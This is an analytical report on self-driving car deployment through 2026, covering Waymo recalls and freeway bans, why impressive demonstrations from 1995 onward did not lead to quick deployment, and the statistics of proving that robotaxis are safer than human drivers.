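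Waymo has so far dealt with floods mostly by keeping its cars away from them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. The interim remedy was to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent fix. Waymo still operates in rainy cities, but passengers may not be able to get a ride during a storm.

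Construction zones are the clearest example of a problem that recurred after a fix. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving and improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into active construction lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software might have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo took the cars off freeways again. By 29 June all its driverless cars had new software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one.

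Waymo says it first returned to freeways on 25 June, although *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) was still reporting a gradual return on 29 July. Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one of those three, three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV pointed out that the incidents came after the corrective measures of May. Waymo described the incidents as largely isolated.

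Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the other states too, to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By the end of November it had filed another recall, but its only remedy was staying off freeways. The company says nobody was hurt in the autumn's closed-lane incidents, but the record is still poor for a fault that Waymo had studied closely, fixed twice and reported to the regulator as corrected.

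Driverless cars also have trouble with police officers, who can overrule the signs and lights the cars normally follow. Waymo's second recall of November came after a collision at an intersection, where one of its cars had followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the update was complete on 6 November. The same day, highway patrol cars were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway when a Waymo tried to overtake by briefly using the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. This doesn't show that the update failed, because the update was for hand signals at intersections, but it does suggest that each kind of emergency scene may need its own repair.

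### Stopping in the way

When a robotaxi can't handle a situation, it usually stops. This is often the safest choice for its passengers, but it can be a nuisance or a danger to everyone behind it. In June 2022 a group of Cruise taxis stopped at the same San Francisco intersection and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. In December 2025 a power cut in the city left Waymo cars standing at dark traffic lights.

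In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped and got help from remote staff 161,824 times, or about four times for every 100 rides. Some of these stops may have lasted only moments, so they didn't all necessarily block a street. Hubbard found that the cars made 4.9 such stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, so three months of updates had not made them less likely to need help.

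### Collisions

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in that quarter, down from 291, although its cars drove more. The rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such data. The count includes any contact, however slight, regardless of fault. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure depends heavily on which drivers and roads are chosen for the comparison.

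The case that has drawn the most attention happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody from the company on board hit a child who ran across a street in Santa Monica, California, from behind a double-parked SUV. It was drop-off time at an elementary school less than two blocks away, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Many human drivers would have hit the child too, but the car's speed before the child appeared matters as much as its braking, because a careful driver who saw the school, the children and the parked cars might already have been going very slowly.

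### One mistake, many cars

Driverless cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake, whereas if a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly. The seven Waymo cars that entered the closed lanes on 18 May all ran the same software, as did the five that made the Phoenix mistake on a single day in April. The school-bus fault was in one release, which reached Waymo's whole driverless fleet within weeks.

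This also makes repairs fast. Waymo replaced the school-bus software in 12 days and the construction-zone software in about two weeks, without bringing any cars in for service. Human drivers can't all learn something that quickly. But the company still has to find the right repair, and the second round of construction-zone incidents shows that a fix can pass its tests and still not be enough.

A fault shared across the fleet can also quickly shut down part of the service. Waymo stopped offering freeway routes in five metropolitan areas within days of one state's order. A forecast of "robotaxis on freeways by the end of 2026" would have looked likely to come true on 1 November and unlikely to by the end of the month.

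### Which parts have come true

The table compares these facts with the six parts of a forecast. Its last column lists the stricter interpretations that no company meets as of early December 2026.

| Part of the forecast | What has come true, and for which company | What no company offers yet |
|---|---|---|
| What the car can do | Whole trips, every day, for the public: Waymo, Baidu and, in mostly small zones, Tesla | Dependable handling of road closures, police directions and school buses |
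| Where | Parts of 13 to 15 US metropolitan areas: Waymo. Parts of six, one of them with safety drivers: Tesla | Every road that a person could drive |
| Without whom | Nobody from the company in the car: Waymo, Zoox, Baidu, and Tesla in part of its service | A public service with no remote staff to help the cars |
| For whom | Taxi riders: all four companies. Private owners in slow freeway traffic only: Mercedes-Benz | A private car that takes its owner from door to door unsupervised |
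| At what scale | About 1.5 million rides a month in California, with some 4,500 cars nationwide: Waymo | More than a tiny share of the nearly 300 million vehicles in the United States |
| By when | Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026: Waymo, though not every city it announced for 2026 has opened | Any of the dates given for a private car that needs no supervision |

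## Why did successful demonstrations not lead to quick deployment?

No company offers a private car that takes its owner from door to door unsupervised. Yet cars have made impressive trips since 1995, when a minivan steered itself across most of the United States. In June 2025 a Tesla drove across Austin to its buyer with nobody inside. It was natural to conclude from such drives that the product was nearly ready.

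A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, usually under conditions that the organisers chose. Reliable deployment means regular service to the public, with failures so rare that nobody has to watch the road. The gap between the two is mostly a matter of failure rates, because a system that fails far too often for public service can still complete a demonstration.

### Failures per trip, per year and per day

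Suppose a car fails at random and needs rescue once every m miles on average. Its chance of driving any one mile without rescue is 1 − 1/m, so its chance of driving L miles in a row without rescue is (1 − 1/m)^L, which is almost exactly exp(−L/m) when m is large.

If a car averages 1,000 miles between failures (m = 1,000), it completes 99% of 10-mile trips without one, so it looks like a finished product to a passenger. But a private owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have 12 failures a year on average, and the chance of a year without any would be about 1 in 160,000. A fleet driving a million miles a day would average 1,000 failures a day.

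| Average miles between failures | Chance of a clean 10-mile trip | Failures a year for one owner (12,000 miles) | Failures a day for a fleet (1 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 1,200 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 120 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 12 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 1.2 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 0.12 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 0.012 | 1 |

Someone who watches a demonstration sees only the second column. Nobody could tell 99% reliability from 99.99% by taking a few rides, but an owner would have a failure every month at 99% and one every eight years at 99.99%.

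One team published enough numbers to check the formula. Cosgun, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments*, sent a modified Acura through traffic lights, cross-traffic, construction zones and pedestrians at a test site in California. They completed 44 runs covering 110 km, and the driver intervened three times, mostly because of GPS errors. That is one failure every 37 km (23 miles). The average run was 2.5 km long, so the formula gives a 93% chance of a run without an intervention. If the three interventions fell in different runs, 41 of the 44 runs had none, which is also 93%. A visitor who watched one run would therefore probably have seen no failures, even though the car failed about once every 15 runs. The team wrote that the system needed more work before a full rollout on public roads.

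Most demonstrations don't include a failure count, and the organisers can improve their odds by keeping the route short, picking easy roads and good weather, or repeating the drive until it goes well. They can also put someone in the car to take over.

The formula is a simplification, because real failures cluster during storms, around roadworks and after bad software releases. A fleet averaging 1,000 failures a day would have far fewer on some days and far more on others.

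### Two long drives in 1995

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University drove a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego, and a computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (98.2%), according to Jochem's account in Crowe (2015), *Back to the Future*. The two men had planned their stops and a route mostly along two interstates. They worked the throttle and brake themselves (Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*), so the system was Level 1 on SAE's scale. They also had to steer on newly paved roads without lane markings, and when low sun or shadows interfered with the system.

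That November a German car made a harder trip, with the computer controlling speed as well as steering. Ernst Dickmanns's group, at the German armed forces' university in Munich, had built the car, VaMP. It travelled more than 1,600 km from Munich to Odense in Denmark, about 95% of it automatically, and reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. According to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, on Dickmanns's website, the safety driver triggered each of the more than 400 lane changes, because the car could not detect traffic behind it, and watched for distant obstacles at top speed.

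The longest stretch without an interruption was about 160 km, and five stretches exceeded 100 km. The rest of the automatic driving must have been split into at least eight shorter stretches, so there were at least a dozen interruptions, on average no more than about 80 miles apart. A car that failed every 80 miles on average would still complete a 10-mile motorway demonstration without failing 88% of the time.

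Neither team seems to have misled itself. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2021) explains that the German team wanted to record when the system failed and had to be reset, and that it used those records to decide what to build next. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), Pomerleau recalled that in 1995 his team expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. That was too early, but much closer than most forecasts carmakers made twenty years later with far better cars.

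In 2015 Delphi, the parts supplier, sent an Audi 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, and the car did 99% of the driving. The percentage had been 98.2% twenty years earlier, but this understates the progress because the Audi did much more, including controlling its own speed and handling traffic circles. Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* mentions two interventions, one in a construction zone and one when the car would not move into a busy left lane. If there were no others, the car averaged 1,700 miles per intervention.

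Delphi also had to report its test driving in California to the state. From October 2014 to November 2015 it recorded 405 disengagements in 16,662 miles, or one every 41 miles, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. This is consistent with the road trip, because interstates are easier than city streets and engineers often test where a car struggles. But anyone who judged Delphi's cars by the road trip would have thought them about forty times more reliable than they were in testing.

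### Races in a desert and on an air base

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised three competitions whose failures were public. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best travelled 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). Eighteen months later, five of 23 vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, four of them in under seven and a half hours, as Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports.

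In November 2007, six of the 11 finalists in the third competition, the Urban Challenge, completed a course in a staged city with moving traffic. The conditions, which DARPA describes in detail, were much easier than those in a real city. The course was on a former air base and was lined with miles of protective barriers. The teams received a map two days ahead, though they learned which points to visit only five minutes before starting. Thirty professional drivers in reinforced cars provided the traffic, and a chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed each robot. Officials halted one robot just before it would have driven into a building, and two others collided at low speed.

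The competition included no pedestrians or cyclists, as *Autonomous Driving* (2014) points out. It also had no traffic lights, and the teams that came first and second acknowledged that they could not have handled them, according to *Self-Driving Cars* (2019). For a company planning a taxi service, learning to handle all three was a large part of the remaining work.

### A blind man rides alone

On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through Austin in a small Google prototype with nobody else in it. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes two rides that led up to this one, the first in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and the second in 2014 in a closed parking lot. For the 2015 ride Google chose a sunny morning and ordinary streets. The route ran from a park to a doctor's office, according to Waymo (2017), and Waymo (2020)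 gives the car's top speed as 25 mph. Along the route, the car handled four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian pushing a stroller.

Google's test record shows why it could do this but not open a service. Its cars drove 424,331 miles in California in the 14 months to November 2015, with 341 disengagements, or one about every 1,240 miles. If Mahan's trip was five miles long, a car with that record would have completed it 99.6% of the time, and probably more often on streets as quiet as these. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a day would have failed about 800 times daily. So it was reasonable for Google to let Mahan ride alone while keeping test drivers in the rest of the fleet.

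Waymo (2023) announced testing in Austin more than seven years after Mahan's driverless trip there, and the public service opened in 2025.

### Tesla's video and Tesla's delivery

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto and then parking. Musk wrote that it did so with "no human input at all". According to Claims Journal (2023), Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that the car used a 3D map of a route fixed in advance, that drivers took over during test runs, and that a car hit a fence while trying to park itself. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, and that customers' cars could not do this at the time.

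Tesla's report to California for 2016 lists 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or one every three miles. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* noted that nearly all happened in four cars over one long weekend that October, possibly during filming. Consumer Watchdog says more firmly that the cars were being driven to film advertisements, and adds that it was raining.

If those miles were takes for the video, Tesla could have expected one or two clean ones. A car that fails every three miles on average completes a 10-mile route about once in 28 attempts, and the weekend's driving was enough for about 50 attempts. The real route may have been shorter or longer than 10 miles, and the engineers were presumably fixing things as they went. Even so, a car that could hardly ever make the trip unaided could have produced a flawless film.

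The June 2025 delivery was far more impressive because nobody was in the car. A Model Y drove about 15 miles from Tesla's Austin factory to its buyer (George 2025, *A Tesla Model Y Drove Itself 15 Miles*). The trip took about half an hour, and Transport Topics' *Musk Says First Tesla Drove Itself From Factory to Customer* gives the top speed as 72 mph. Musk said that no remote operator controlled the car. Tesla chose the route and the day, and the trip took place in Austin, where the company had opened its taxi service less than a week before.

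Linklater reports in *Tesla Model Y self-drives from factory to its new owner* that the car used Tesla's robotaxi software for the trip and then went back to the standard, supervised version. The buyer therefore could not legitimately have the car repeat the trip unsupervised. Linklater also remarks that nobody would have seen the video if something had gone wrong. Even a car that failed once every 100 miles on average would have completed the trip 86% of the time.

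Fortune (2025) could not tell whether the delivery was a one-off. *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that people on Polymarket, a prediction market, were betting on whether Tesla would launch a robotaxi service that month, and that the market's rules specifically excluded cars that delivered themselves from the factory.

The table gives the time from each drive until the public could ride with nobody from the company in the car. For the first four rows, that date is October 2020, when Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. For the two Tesla rows, it is January 2026, when taxi rides without a monitor began in Austin.

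| Demonstration | Who could step in | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, July 1995 | Two researchers, who also controlled the speed | 25 years |
| Dickmanns, November 1995 | Safety driver | 25 years |
| DARPA Urban Challenge, November 2007 | Officials with emergency stops | 13 years |
| Google, October 2015 | Nobody in the car | 5 years |
| Tesla video, October 2016 | Person in the driver's seat | 9 years |
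| Tesla delivery, June 2025 | Nobody in the car | 7 months |

The two drives on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat had the shortest waits before deployment. Six cases are too few to prove much, and later demonstrations naturally start closer to deployment. Still, a company that removes its safety driver risks a crash in public, so doing this is better evidence of its confidence than the length of the route. The two 1995 drives were on motorways, and the wait for driverless motorway rides is not over, since Waymo has withdrawn its freeway rides.

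### The long tail

Most driving consists of a few situations that come up constantly, such as following a lane or stopping at a light. The rest is a long list of situations that each come up rarely, which engineers call the long tail. Waymo's account of Mahan's ride describes two that the car was ready for, a couple on unicycles and a car going the wrong way down a narrow street. Engineers can prepare for the rare situations they think of, but the ones they miss cause problems, and a 15-mile drive will probably include none of those.

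A large fleet regularly encounters events that are rare for any one driver. An American who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, and Waymo's cars in California now drive that far every two days. An event that a typical driver sees once in a lifetime therefore happens to Waymo there about every other day. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, has likewise said that events exceptional for a person become common for the fleet.

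The tail also includes many variations on familiar things, such as roadworks. In 1995 VaMP could not handle construction sites, because its cameras were black-and-white and German roadworks put yellow lines on top of the white ones. Delphi's driver had to take over in a construction zone in 2015. In 2026 Waymo's cars were barred from California's freeways because of trouble with construction zones and lane closures. Each generation of cars handled roadworks that the previous one could not, but then met an arrangement of cones, signs and impatient drivers that nobody had prepared it for.

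### Does every "nine" cost the same?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained that it was not close because a demonstration may work only 90% of the time. Reliability then has to rise to 99%, 99.9% and beyond, and each additional "nine" takes about as much work as the last. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

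In the arithmetic above, each nine is a tenfold increase in m. A good demonstration needs one or two nines, but an owner who will accept one failure in eight years needs four. If Karpathy is right, a team that spent five years getting to an excellent demonstration may have five or more years to go, even though the car already looks finished to an outsider.

Whether each nine takes the same amount of work depends on how quickly problems become rarer. If a car's possible problems are ranked from most to least common and each is half as common as the one before, fixing three or four more always cuts failures about tenfold, so every nine takes the same work. But if the tenth problem is a hundredth as common as the first, and the hundredth is a ten-thousandth as common, the failures left after K repairs are roughly proportional to 1/K, and each nine takes ten times as many repairs as the last.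 This second pattern is closer to what people mean by a long tail. Karpathy's rule then holds only if each repair keeps taking less work, for instance because a bigger fleet collects more examples and engineers can train the software on many rare cases at once.

There is some evidence for a steady pace, measured in nines, or tenfold improvements. The best distance in DARPA's desert races rose from 7.5 to 132 miles in 18 months, a little over one nine. Google's cars improved by 0.6 of a nine in roughly a year, from about 1,240 miles per disengagement to about 5,100 in 2016, when they had 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles, according to *The Numbers Don't Lie* (Davies, 2017). Karpathy's estimate for Tesla is equivalent to about half a nine a year. These rates are fairly similar, though the cars were at very different stages.

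But the comparison is rough, because it sets a best distance against an average, and California had no standard for when a test driver should take over. It also measures progress per year, while Karpathy's claim was about the work each nine takes. Google was surely spending far more in 2016 than a university team spent in 2005, so each nine probably cost a lot more by then.

Waymo's recent expansion seems at first to count against Karpathy, who called the deployments at the time "pretty minimal" in that interview. Waymo served five US cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026. It could not have expanded this fast if it had to start again from the first "nine" of reliability (90%) in every new city, so most of the reliability it built up in Phoenix and San Francisco must carry over.

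The expansion doesn't show that each additional nine of reliability has become easier to achieve, though. A company that adds nines at a constant rate has nothing it can safely sell for years, then reaches the point where it can sell the same service in many cities at once. One would therefore expect steady progress to produce a slow decade followed by a rapid rollout. Mileage totals don't settle the question either. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla's taxis reached their first million unsupervised miles by early September 2026, and they had nearly doubled that by October. These totals show how fast the service is growing, but they don't measure its reliability, which is miles divided by failures.

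Waymo's California figures include both collisions and stops for remote help. At half a nine a year, or a tenfold drop every two years, failures per mile should fall by about 25% every quarter. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, collisions per million miles fell about 40%, from a little over 10 to 6. The rate of stops for remote help did not fall. One quarter is a short time, but the gap between the two measures is large. Waymo may be concentrating on the dangerous failures, because a remote worker can resolve a stop at little cost.

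Those stops come about once every 200 miles, so roughly one 10-mile trip in 20 would include one. By that measure, Waymo has barely passed its first nine of reliability, yet it gives about 1.5 million rides a month in California. A robotaxi company needs many nines of reliability in avoiding crashes, but it can manage with far fewer in handling confusing situations, as long as it pays people to help the cars that get stuck.

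A fleet that drives ten times as far also needs one more nine of reliability just to keep the number of daily incidents the same, and regulators and newspapers react to the number of incidents, not the rate per mile.

When a car can't handle a situation, a private owner has no staff to call on, and someone asleep in the back seat can't help either. This is probably part of why taxis came first. It may also explain why Tesla, as Lambert reported, wants customers' cars to start out in its own taxi fleet.

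## How much driving shows that a car is reliable?

Remote staff can get a robotaxi moving again when its software can't handle a situation, but they can't undo a crash, and several of the forecasts were about crashes. In January 2021, for instance, Musk expected Tesla's software to become more reliable than a human driver within the year.

Checking that a car is reliable takes a lot of driving, because serious crashes are rare even with human drivers. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to cover the average distance between deaths.

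### Three times the distance

As with a demonstration drive, a car with a small chance R of crashing in each mile has a chance of about exp(−Rn) of driving n miles without a crash. A safety tester who knows that the car drove n miles without a crash can use this formula to work out how high R could still be.

If R were high, such a long clean record would be an unlikely piece of luck. Testers commonly reject any value of R that would give the car less than a 5% chance of that luck, and they call this 95% confidence. For a confidence level C, the borderline case is

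exp(−Rn) = 1 − C, which gives n = −ln(1 − C)/R.

A car has to drive about 3X miles without crashing to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once every X miles, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock put the American death rate into this formula and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so testing a car against their rates takes less driving, 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

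The same formula appears in ISO 21448, a safety standard for assisted and automated driving, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains the conditions for using it. The test routes have to cover the hazards the car will meet in service, so 275 million miles in sunny Phoenix would be weak evidence of how reliable the car is in a Boston winter. If something dangerous happens, the company may have to change the car and start a new test. It can't keep driving until the average is acceptable again, because that gives an unsafe car extra chances to pass.

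### Better than a person

Driving the 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is no worse than a human driver. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance. A car that is 20% safer would average 2.4, so it would pass this test only 9% of the time.

To show an improvement, the tester therefore has to let some deaths happen and count them. If people have a death rate H and the car a lower rate A, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

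n = A × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − A))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer, the test requires about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the 100-car fleet. Without the 0.842, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would miss the improvement half the time. Just measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

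The formula divides by the square of the gap H − A, so a smaller gap requires more miles. If the car is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. A big improvement is much easier to prove, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out. For a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, an exact version of the test needs about 580 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. Paddock said in a RAND statement, quoted by Fortune (2016), that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that had taken years. Waymo's cars now drive that far in less than three days. The study was right that nobody could prove a lower death rate before launch, but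 the largest fleet has since driven enough while carrying passengers to settle other questions about its safety.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 July 2026, its head of AI said that the company's taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Dividing the mileage by three shows that, with 95% confidence, we can rule out rates worse than about one notable incident every 127,000 miles.

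In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated how often human drivers get into crashes that police record. On non-freeway roads in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, the rate was 4.06 per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. Tesla's clean record was therefore compatible with a car that crashes almost twice as often as people do. An ordinary driver would also have about a one in five chance of covering 380,000 miles without a recorded crash. Tesla would have needed about 740,000 clean miles to rule out a crash rate as high as the human one. The 380,000 miles provide no evidence about the rate of deaths.

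The calculation also relies on Tesla's judgment of what was "notable," and an outsider can't check a count of zero without knowing what Tesla would have counted.

Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's taxis drove 558,000 miles with no monitor aboard in their best week that autumn, more than in the whole period up to the July call. In the week to 18 October they covered 438,000 miles in Austin alone, and Musk said the race with Waymo there "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that the comparison was between Tesla's latest week and Waymo's spring average of 406,000 miles, and that Waymo drove seven times as far nationally. Either way, mileage is only half of the reliability calculation.

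If Tesla's nearly 2 million unsupervised miles to October had been free of injury crashes, the bound would be about one per 670,000 miles, just matching the human rate of one per 660,000 in the IIHS figures. But in September a Tesla taxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the case from NHTSA's files as a collision with a minor injury. With one event instead of none, a tester needs 4.7X miles instead of 3X, so 2 million miles would not be enough if hitting the pothole counts as a crash.

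Headlines about Tesla's crashes have the opposite weakness, since they count crashes without giving the miles driven. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covers the first two months of service of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish article, four of the eight crashes happened in driverless service, none at more than about 5 mph. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver. Four crashes at such low speeds are weak evidence of danger, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from them without the Cybercab's mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that regulators collect crash reports to spot problems, and that these reports can't support safety rankings.

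### What Waymo has measured

Waymo publishes its mileage, though no national rule requires it to. According to its safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. The crash counts and intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences, with the human rate treated as exact.

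| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes, against the number expected from people | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

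The method comes from papers that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. At Waymo's current benchmark, people would have had twelve or thirteen serious crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction would mean about two. With counts that small, the interval for the reduction runs from roughly 40% to 98%. The 215 million miles driven since then have narrowed it to between 85% and 99%.

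The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study liability claims. Unlike crash counts, these claims take fault into account, because someone has to hold the car responsible. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers, adjusted by postal code. It found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. With no injury claims over that distance, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about one every 1.3 million miles.

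The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population in that study. The reductions were slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when Waymo was compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment. All four reductions were statistically significant.

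### An outside check

Waymo's employees wrote most of this research, and the company has a great deal to gain from it. Waymo answers that reviewers checked the method and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. That addresses arithmetic errors but not Waymo's choices, such as which human drivers to compare its cars with.

The IIHS study is the best test of those choices. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, leaving aside the cars' expensive sensors and the companies' fame. They judged 78% too minor to report. Of the rest, which included every incident they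 rated "maybe", 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and they hit the car in front 91% less often.

The results varied by city and type of crash. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two crashes. The study found no improvement for cyclists, but with only three crashes, the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times higher. Waymo's larger count, to June 2026, includes 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had.

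The check is not completely independent. The mileage comes from Waymo, and two of the three researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. The paper is also a preprint. But the researchers judged every crash themselves and used their own benchmark, and both choices could easily have produced results unfavorable to the company.

### Which humans?

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.28 for human drivers in the Bay Area.

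Two adjustments explain most of the gap. A government estimate is that drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. The IIHS researchers didn't do this because they had already removed the minor Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported. Waymo also weights its figure towards the dense streets where its taxis work and where people crash more often, while the IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs.

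The table compares Waymo's injury-crash rate with both benchmarks. The last column is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only police-recorded injuries in crashes by human drivers, and it ignores how crowded the streets are. The IIHS rates cover earlier years, up to 2024.

| Area | Waymo's rate, per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Reduction | IIHS rate for people | Reduction |
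|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.36 | 59% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.28 | 48% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.75 | 51% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.44 | 64% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the benchmarks. In San Francisco, most of the difference comes from geography, so the 90% figure there depends heavily on Waymo's weighting. Some weighting is surely right, since downtown San Francisco is harder to drive in than a suburb. Even without it, Waymo's cars do much better than the benchmark in all four places. A reduction of about half in injury crashes is close to a lower bound for these cities, and Waymo's 82% is a reasonable estimate, though the company has an interest in the result.

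The average driver is also a low bar in one sense, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Removing those crashes would roughly halve the human death rate. Waymo's serious-injury rate is about a twentieth of the average, so it is probably still lower than that of sober, attentive drivers, though nobody can calculate their rate properly because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The right benchmark depends on the forecast. "Safer than a human driver" is usually a claim about the people now on the road, but a careful parent deciding whether to put a child in a robotaxi might want the tougher benchmark.

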